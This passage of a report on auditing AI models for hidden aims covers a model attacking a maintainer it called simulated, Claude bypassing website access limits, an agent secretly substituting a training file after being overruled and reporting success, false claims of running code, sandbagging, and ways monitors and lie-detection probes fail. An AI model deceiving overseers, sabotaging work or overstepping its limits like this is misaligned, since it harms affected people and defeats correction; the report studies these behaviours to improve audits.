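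With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who only asked questions would have found that the model understood the situation, and might have wrongly expected it not to attack the maintainer.

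Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such tools too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would probably have sometimes favored the opposite conclusion, so this pattern suggests bias.

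AISI's results match Anthropic's, but the two organizations discussed their findings as they worked, so the investigations were not fully independent. Both arranged for METR to do a separate review. Under its initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

Simulated tests raise another difficulty, because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behavior seriously anyway, since models have also claimed to be in a simulation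 when dealing with real people.

### Do AI judges believe too much?

Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and these monitors also have to assess whether a model's explanation is true. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incidents and found that Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

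Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm it was doing. When given only the actions and the computers' responses, the monitor flagged nothing.

The Mythos 5 case resembles truth bias, but a single incident can't show whether AI judges generally believe too much. To find out, researchers need to give them both true and false statements, as Markowitz and Levine did in their 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people described their feelings about friends, Gemini judged about 72% of the statements honest, compared with about 57% for the human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review. But when it judged interviews about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the people liars. Because Gemini's bias depended on the setting, a monitor that trusts too much in one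 kind of test may accuse too readily in another.

AI judges also produced many of the figures in Anthropic's reassessment. They classified the models' reasoning and answers, and staff could check only some of their decisions. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons, such as 27% for private questions and 13% for ordinary ones, than in any single percentage, because a judge that is too lenient will probably be too lenient in both conditions.

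### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes less serious cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

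Anthropic identified these cases from its own tests and internal use, then notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations and gave less detail about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects real websites during those tests even if a model wrongly concludes that the sites are simulated.

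## Can questions, confessions or lie detectors reveal what a model hides?

Nobody had an independent record of what Mythos 5 believed, so Anthropic had to infer it from conflicting evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a secret in a model and testing whether an investigator who doesn't know the secret can find it. In these tests, models trained to conceal something rarely admit it when asked, but varied and indirect prompts often reveal it. Confession training and lie detectors have worked well in some settings and badly in others, and researchers often can't be sure that the models they tested were lying.

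### Models trained to keep a secret

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing methods on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. At first many of them confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them again to resist confessing. Some were trained only on examples of evasive answers, while others were also penalized for confessing.

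An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and change its instructions. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
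| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In the second, it writes what a user might say next, and in the third, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. A second AI model wrote varied prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent often neglected them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

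Even the successes in ordinary chat seldom came from a confession. A model that flatters everyone also flatters the investigator, so the agent could observe the behavior directly. The agent had more trouble with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and balanced feedback to everyone else. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. This resembles Levine's diagnostic questioning, because the agent chose a comparison that would distinguish a biased model from a fair one.

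*AuditBench* is therefore evidence against relying on a model's admissions, but also that a skilled questioner can learn a lot without them. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* supports the second point. In two of its three settings, the best methods for drawing out a model's secret knowledge were writing the start of its answers and having it write in the assistant's or the user's role.

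Skilled prompting was much less effective on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and penalized for confessing. The average success rate across the tools was 22.2% on these models, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had seen only examples of evasion. These models may have been easier because completing a text resembles how they learned the behavior. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents a hidden aim that a commercial model might acquire by accident, so we can't use either percentage to predict how a real audit would go.

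Tools that read or alter the models' internal states also helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that were penalized for confessing, the tools lowered it by about four points. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model's planted behavior was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent reported that the model was trying to please the user.

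The scoring was lenient, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also had a planted behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

### Models that confess to things they haven't done

The agent was less successful when models were steered towards honesty than when it used chat alone. To steer a model, researchers compare its internal states when it gives honest and dishonest answers, then add the difference to its internal states while it writes. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed that their answers had changed and spent its time on false leads.

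Models can also confess falsely without steering. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Sheshadri and colleagues built their main set, has little ability to report on itself. When they prepared training examples for a lie detector, they discarded any case in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying. Even occasional false confessions matter if few models have anything to hide. Suppose one model in 20 had a hidden goal and confessed to it whenever asked, while the other models falsely confessed on 20% of questions. About 79% of the confessions would then be false.

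People who confess falsely have often been pressured for hours, but a model can confess falsely after a single question. An auditor can measure the problem by asking the same questions of a similar model that has nothing to confess.

### Training models to confess

Developers could also train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer when a system message asks for one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

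Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. They argue that models will confess because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more than trying. If a confession that hides the cheating would fool its judge half the time, the model does better to confess honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. An honest confession should easily meet that bar, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

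OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and it learned to label sentences "(12)" or "(18)" whatever their real length. The judge caught fewer of these failures as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the failures.

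Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. This is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in half the runs, it confessed to about 91% of its misconduct, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it confessed to only about 56%. The 4.4% excludes false admissions, in which the model followed its instructions but confessed to breaking them. OpenAI says most errors came from honest confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous.

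That explanation is reassuring about this model, but if the model seldom tried to hide its misconduct, its confessions don't show what a model with a reason to hide something would do. The training may have made the confessions more thorough without making them more honest.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version's confessions more often named the misconduct and the objective it violated. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because false confessions were already rare. The trained model did worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model had learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions often acknowledged giving wrong answers but omitted that it did so to stay below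 the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but an auditor looking for hidden aims would need to know why the model gave wrong answers.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests models under more pressure to conceal. Researchers trained a model to admit, when asked, that it had answered a factual question wrongly. They then gave it a task with a hidden objective that it had to pursue without a monitor noticing, and questioned it afterwards. According to the paper, questioning detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for a model without the training. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that were correct. A score of 0.98 requires both shares to be at least 96%, so missed cases and false admissions were both rare. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective.

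This is the best result here for any kind of confession, but the model received its hidden objective as part of the task and only had to repeat what it had just read. A model that acquired an objective in training may have no description of it to repeat. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the method also makes models give more wrong answers to questions like those in the training. The model had learned to answer half of those training questions falsely.

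### Asking a model to judge its own answers

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared several honesty and lie-detection techniques in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of their work, reports that simple approaches worked best. General honesty training raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. The researchers also had models classify their own statements as true or lies in a separate step, which gave an accuracy index between 0.82 and 0.88.

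The National Research Council used this index, which machine-learning researchers call AUROC, for the polygraph. Here it measures how often a lie looks more suspicious than an honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the models in the comparison had learned to lie in training but could still recognize their lies when asked separately.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, with about 200,000 examples from eight model families. Qwen3-235B, the most capable judge in the comparison, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple questions. The smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording. Asking whether "the AI" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a part avoids breaking character.

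The near-perfect scores call for some caution because, in one setting, the transcripts included an instruction to lie, which made the job easy for any judge who could read it. An auditor looking for a secret that a model acquired in training would have no such instruction.

Hopkins and colleagues also trained Gemma to recognize lies. Its index rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it was trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than before. Training on one kind of pretended inability helped it recognize deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the surface features of each kind of lie rather than what lies have in common.

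### How can researchers know that a model lied?

When a student cheats in one of Levine's experiments and denies it, the researchers can be fairly sure that the student knows the denial is false. To tell whether an AI model is lying, researchers first have to establish what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (saying what one believes) from accuracy (believing what is true). It found that larger models are more accurate but not more honest.

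Hopkins and colleagues established what a model believed by asking it each question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they counted it as a possible lie. When they had GPT-5 check these labels against all the available information, about 25% changed. If the new labels are right, a perfect lie detector would have seemed wrong about a quarter of the time when scored against the old ones.

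Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model can give contradictory answers without lying. For example, the pressure may change what the model believes. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. The claim was false, but it may have been honest.

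A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether anyone has broken into a secure facility. Gemini denied the break-in, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. MASK would count the denial as dishonest, but Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone, and by Levine's definition an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying.

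A third possibility is that the model is reacting out of habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply react to the name. To test for this, researchers can change what the other party seems to know and see whether the model's behavior changes. A model that is deceiving strategically should give up a trick that no longer works, while one acting out of habit should continue.

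Hopkins and colleagues found a case that is hard to classify even with the full record. They showed models a series of questions in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it with plausible reasons unrelated to the star. The explanation is false, but the model may not know why it chose the answer. If it doesn't know, it is inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one, and training in honesty would not help it report the star.

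Researchers can search a model's chain of thought for evidence of what it believes, but then they can study only lies that the model reveals in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, since establishing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection. The lies that would worry an auditor most leave no trace in the reasoning, so they are the hardest to include in a test.

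### How does an activation probe work?

An activation probe looks for lies in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. To train one, researchers collect statements, label them honest or dishonest, and record these numbers as the model reads or writes each one. They then fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that gives high scores to one group and low scores to the other. They choose a cut-off, often one that flags only 1% of ordinary answers. Finally, they test the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably of a different kind.

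In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Even that would be an excellent result, because the probe would be about 73 times as likely to flag a lie as a truthful answer. If 5% of answers were lies, about 79% of the flags would be right.

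However, many of these tests used models that were instructed to lie. To test lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits that the models denied when asked. One model believed the user was a woman. When asked, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used "allée" and "contente", the forms for a female speaker. Unlike the makers of many earlier test models, the researchers checked that the hidden belief affected answers to new kinds of questions.

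They then compared the detectors' balanced accuracy on instructed and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
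| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe flagged trained lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. For the new probe, the difference was 30 points. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the chain of thought, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this judge had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only responses in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

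The detectors failed for different reasons. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an accuracy index of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often scored them higher than honest answers, but the cut-off chosen on ordinary conversations didn't suit the new models. An auditor could correct the cut-off only with known lies from the model under investigation. The new probe did well again, at 0.85, when the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary model's instructions. Training had apparently made that lie harder for the probe to detect. The other two detectors did badly on this kind of lie whether the secret came from training or from instructions.

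All four detectors worked better on instructed lies from more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. Nobody has shown that the same is true of trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model lacks a certain goal, though they might still be useful alongside other methods.

### The role-play test

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether probes detect truth or something that usually accompanies it. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions once truthfully, as an ordinary assistant, and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

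At first most of the existing probes did well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role and no true answer did, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognizing the instruction. The researchers therefore placed the true answers after the role-play instruction too. In another test, they asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule, as in "(13)", and the wrong one obeyed it, as in "[11]". The table gives the accuracy index for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

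| What the probe learned from | Original answers | All answers after the role-play instruction | Square-bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same request | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

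A score far below 0.5 means the probe consistently got the answers backwards. In the square-bracket test, the first four probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Von Klinski and colleagues think this happens because models learn in training that they should be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule, and a probe can end up detecting rule-breaking instead of lying.

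The researchers trained their own probe on simple facts, including cases in which the model was instructed to answer wrongly. They designed this training to separate truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score in the square-bracket test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the training included no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. On the other two models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 in both role-play tests.

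There are probably other misleading signals that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the square-bracket test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when all the answers followed the role-play instruction. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, describes a similar problem, in which all five simple probes tested got at least one new set of examples backwards.

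Another objection is that a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict the answers it gives as an ordinary assistant, and because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. That definition makes sense for protecting users from misinformation. But a probe meant to detect an intention to deceive may correctly ignore open role-play, so a low score on that test is not always a fault. The square-bracket test is harder to dismiss because it involves no role.

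### Is a probe more like a cue or like independent evidence?

The results so far suggest that a probe is like a cue. A measurement that separates lies from truths in one set of examples often fails in the next, as the four cues in ten Brinke's study of public appeals did. Rule-breaking can trigger some probes even when there is no lie, much as nervousness can make people suspect an honest speaker. A probe also can't use context. EleutherAI found that an AI judge reading the whole transcript could use its own knowledge to estimate what the suspect model knew, and Levine recommends a similar approach for human listeners.

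One argument for treating a probe as independent evidence is that a model has much less control over its internal computation than over the explanation it writes. Many human liars feel no fear or guilt that their demeanor could reveal, but a model that knowingly contradicts a fact probably has to represent that fact somewhere. If so, the probes' poor results reflect badly chosen training examples, and better ones should help. The new probe's success in the role-play test supports this view, and decades of research on human cues have produced no comparable improvement.

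A probe doesn't rely on the model's words, but even a perfect one would show only what the model believes, and the model could be wrong. Helen's letter from the electricity supplier, by contrast, depended on whether a payment had arrived. If Mythos 5 had really convinced itself that its targets were simulated, the probe would have found no lie while the model attacked real computers. Developers can also spoil a probe by using it in training. *Avoiding AI Deception* warns that the model may then learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

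A probe is therefore more like a polygraph than like a cue or a bank record. Both measure something that is hard to control, and the readings of both can have more than one cause. The National Research Council's advice that a failed polygraph test should lead only to further investigation would also suit probes. If a probe flags a model's statement that it has no information about the user's gender, the auditor could ask for several French translations and compare them with those of an ordinary model, which also has to choose a gender but has no secret belief about the user. A consistent difference would be evidence against the denial even if the probe had flagged it by luck.

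## Should AI audits rest on corroborating evidence?

Comparing translations lets an auditor test a denial without relying on the model's account of itself. Research on human lies suggests taking the same approach to AI audits in general. The argument has four premises:

1. The tone and confidence of a model's answers reveal little about whether they are true.
2. Deception comes to light mainly through information that the deceiver does not control.
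3. Auditors can obtain such information about AI models.
4. This information can confirm or contradict the claims that auditors most need to check.

If all four are true, auditors should base their conclusions on corroborating evidence and use a model's own answers mainly to decide what to check. The argument is strong for claims about what a model has done but weaker for claims about what it would do, which are often the reason for the audit.

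Auditors can sort their evidence much as Levine sorts the information available to a listener:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Tone, confidence | A false answer can sound the same as a true one |
| Content | Claims, stated reasoning | The model writes all of it |
| Context | Action logs, file changes, training data, reruns, third-party reports | It may be incomplete or ambiguous, and the model may have altered it |

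A chain of thought belongs with content, because the model writes it. Activation probes fit none of the three rows, because their readings come from inside the model but the model doesn't write them.

### "I ran the tests and they passed"

Suppose an AI agent repairs a company's payment software and reports, "I ran the tests and they passed." An auditor can look in the log for the command that runs the tests, the version of the code they ran on and the results. If the log is complete and contains no such command, the claim is false. The auditor should also check whether the agent changed the tests, since an agent that deleted the failing ones could truthfully report that the rest passed. Rerunning the original tests on a clean copy of the code is safer still, because the result doesn't depend on anything the agent recorded.

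Models do make false claims of this kind. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). This version had no tool for running code but often told users it had run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a program to find a large prime number. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

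These answers were confident and specific, so anyone judging them by tone or amount of detail would probably have believed them. Transluce could dismiss the claims to have run code without considering how they sounded, because the model had no way to run code. Manner may be an even worse guide to honesty in models than in people, since developers train models to write fluently whether or not the answer is right.

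The study established that o3's claims were false but not whether o3 knew it, so it doesn't show that the model was lying in Levine's sense. Transluce suggested that o3 may have invented explanations partly because it could no longer access its reasoning from earlier turns. Ordinary users may also have had a different experience, because OpenAI gave the released version tools for running code.

### When the log agrees with a false report

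A log can also support a false report. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The team planned to remove certain concepts from a model's internal states during training. Gemini objected, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini then planted a file of zeros, which the training program loaded in place of the approved file. The run finished normally but removed nothing. The log recorded success, and Gemini reported the same without mentioning the file.

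The project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes. Gemini admitted the substitution. It later said the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

This case is compatible with the premise that deception comes to light through outside information, even though a question revealed what the log did not. The log recorded only that the program had finished without crashing, but other records contradicted Gemini's report. The planted file was still there, and measurements taken during training had hardly changed. An auditor could have discovered the substitution without asking Gemini anything, by comparing the file that the program loaded with the approved one.

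The questions worked because they were about specific facts the leader could check. Gemini might have answered a general question such as "Did everything go well?" with the same misleading summary. In other runs, Gemini changed the training program itself and made up the results the team expected, so an auditor would need records the agent could not edit.

### "I have no hidden aim"

Suppose the agent tells the auditor, "I have no hidden aim." This is a claim about how the agent tends to act, including in situations that have not yet arisen and that no log covers. A complete record of Aldrich Ames's life up to March 1985 would have shown no espionage, but he began spying the following month.

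Records can still count against such a denial, for example if they show that the agent secretly sent the company's code to a competitor. But a clean record can't prove that the denial is true. Under Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), misalignment includes processing inside a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable, and this processing "need not be observable".

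Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers a model so cautious about getting caught that it does nothing wrong, or nothing noticeable, for many months after release. Anthropic accepts that good behavior would not be enough evidence in that case. But it thinks this strategy is very unlikely in models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen clumsier attempts first.

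A model could also have a harmful tendency without any strategy to hide it. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans on models that pass standard safety tests but misbehave when a particular subject comes up. In one case, the trigger was a mention of the sea. An auditor who didn't know this would have little reason to mention the sea in a test, and the model might honestly deny having the tendency.

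A clean audit is stronger evidence that an agent has no hidden aim if the audit was likely to expose one. Suppose an auditor starts with a 5% suspicion that the agent has such an aim. If an agent with the aim would reveal it in 80% of audits, a clean result reduces the suspicion to about 1%. If the agent usually recognized audits and would reveal the aim in only 10% of them, the suspicion would fall only to about 4.5%.

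The auditor can make progress by replacing the general denial with narrower claims. For example, "I don't favor my own developer" implies that the agent will treat companies alike, which an auditor can test with pairs of requests that differ only in the company's name. In *AuditBench*, a similar comparison produced the best results on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But each test covers only one possible aim in a limited range of situations, and nobody can list every aim a model might have.

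### What auditors can do with a model

Auditors can examine a model in ways that no detective could examine a person. Once an interviewer reveals the lock's record to Paul, he knows what evidence there is, but an auditor can show the evidence to one copy of a model and withhold it from another, and neither will remember the other's interview. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's explanation by rerunning the model with the evidence edited.

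Reruns also show how often a behavior occurs. Lynch and colleagues ran their simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and concealed the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed one intervention. The other ten models concealed none, though many intervened openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

Twenty runs are too few to clear a model. A model that sabotaged 10% of runs would have about a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by searching for failures in a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have produced failures in the others.

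Copies of a model also don't provide independent evidence, because whatever makes one copy answer falsely will probably affect the rest. If 20 copies deny having a hidden aim, the auditor has learned that the model answers consistently, but still needs something outside the answers to compare them with.

A developer can also inspect the material that shaped a model. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating. It found and fixed many problems but missed some, and it has not measured how effective the checks are. It also looked for tasks that might teach a model to seek power, and found nothing concerning.

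A model can pick up a trait from training data that shows no sign of it. In another experiment by Evans, which Qureshi also describes, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. Researchers removed numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too, although someone reading its training data would have seen only numbers. The effect was strongest when both models had the same base model.

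Auditors can also read a model's internal states, though current probes can't settle whether it has a hidden aim.

### What makes models harder to audit

#### Recognizing a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. These remarks are only a partial measure of how often a model recognizes a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

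In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. It committed covert sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, this difference is weak evidence that the possibility of a test affected its behavior. But Gemini 3.1 Pro raised that possibility more often than any other model and committed nearly all the covert sabotage, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out a connection.

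A model that recognizes a test may behave well because auditors are watching, or badly because no real person can get hurt, so auditors can't assume that its real behavior will be worse than what they see. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers followed up on AISI's July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

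Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how realistic the test looks and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. If the improvement came from training, it should remain when signs of a test disappear.

#### Not knowing how common deception is

Nobody knows how often models deceive people in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) can't provide a base rate, because it was based on a search for internet access, and a model can deceive someone without accessing the internet.

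This uncertainty matters even with a good detector. The probe's flags would be right about 79% of the time if one answer in 20 were a lie, but only about 7% of the time if one in 1,000 were.

#### Too much to read, and too late

Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. An AI reviewer makes a search of that size possible, but one from the same family as the model being audited may share that model's mistaken assumptions.

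The volume of records also helps. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including an example. A set of 481 million conversations, the number of transcripts in Anthropic's search, would include about 480 examples, though the auditor would still have to recognize them.

Discovery may also come too late. Anthropic found out in August about a January break-in. A company can usually repair faulty code months later, but it can't easily recover a model that has copied itself to an outside computer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for the company's internal use of models. Records may be enough to deal with reversible harm, but developers have to prevent irreversible harm by blocking the action in advance.

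### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

Lynch and colleagues rely mostly on behavior. They use an automated auditing program to run simulated workplaces, read the transcripts themselves, and check how behavior changes when they alter details. They also read the models' reasoning but treat it cautiously, because it may not reflect what caused an action. *AuditBench* gives this approach some support, because varied prompts exposed more hidden behaviors than tools that read internal states did.

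Behavioral tests can cover only situations that someone thinks of and has the resources to simulate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests may miss behavior that appears only after repeated interactions, conflicting instructions or work towards a long-term goal.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a model's good behavior can conceal a problem. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, he criticizes Anthropic for calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. He thinks Anthropic had only superficially trained away signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions, and that those signs had been useful warnings. On this view, a developer that trains a model against every bad behavior it observes may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing its cause.

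This objection suggests that auditors should look inside the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should aim for a tool like a brain scan that could reveal many kinds of problems, including a tendency to deceive. Soares's warning doesn't depend on such a tool. Mowshowitz quotes another critic who doubts that researchers can read even very simple preferences from a model's internal states. Amodei's proposal is a sensible research goal, but current probes are far from achieving it.

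Other researchers prefer to combine methods. Neel Nanda, who studies models' internal workings at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that such work should be one of several layers of defense. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews also combine several kinds of evidence.

This third position is the most convincing, because some of the methods' known failures differ. A model that recognizes a simulated workplace may still leave traces in its ordinary work. But adding methods helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If three independent checks each missed a hidden aim 30% of the time, all three would miss it in about 3% of cases. If a model could defeat them all by recognizing that it was being tested, using three might be hardly better than using one.

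### How Anthropic's risk reports combine evidence

Anthropic published its first risk report, on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. At the time, it knew of no complete example of such a document from another leading developer. Anthropic (2025) claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

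For each claim, Anthropic asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. For example, Opus 4 might have pretended to be less capable than it was. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, partly because it had trained the model hard to be reliable and partly because the model's limited skill fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. In another test, Opus 4 had to carry out a harmful task secretly while working on an ordinary one. When it could reason in writing first, it could not keep the harmful task out of its reasoning.

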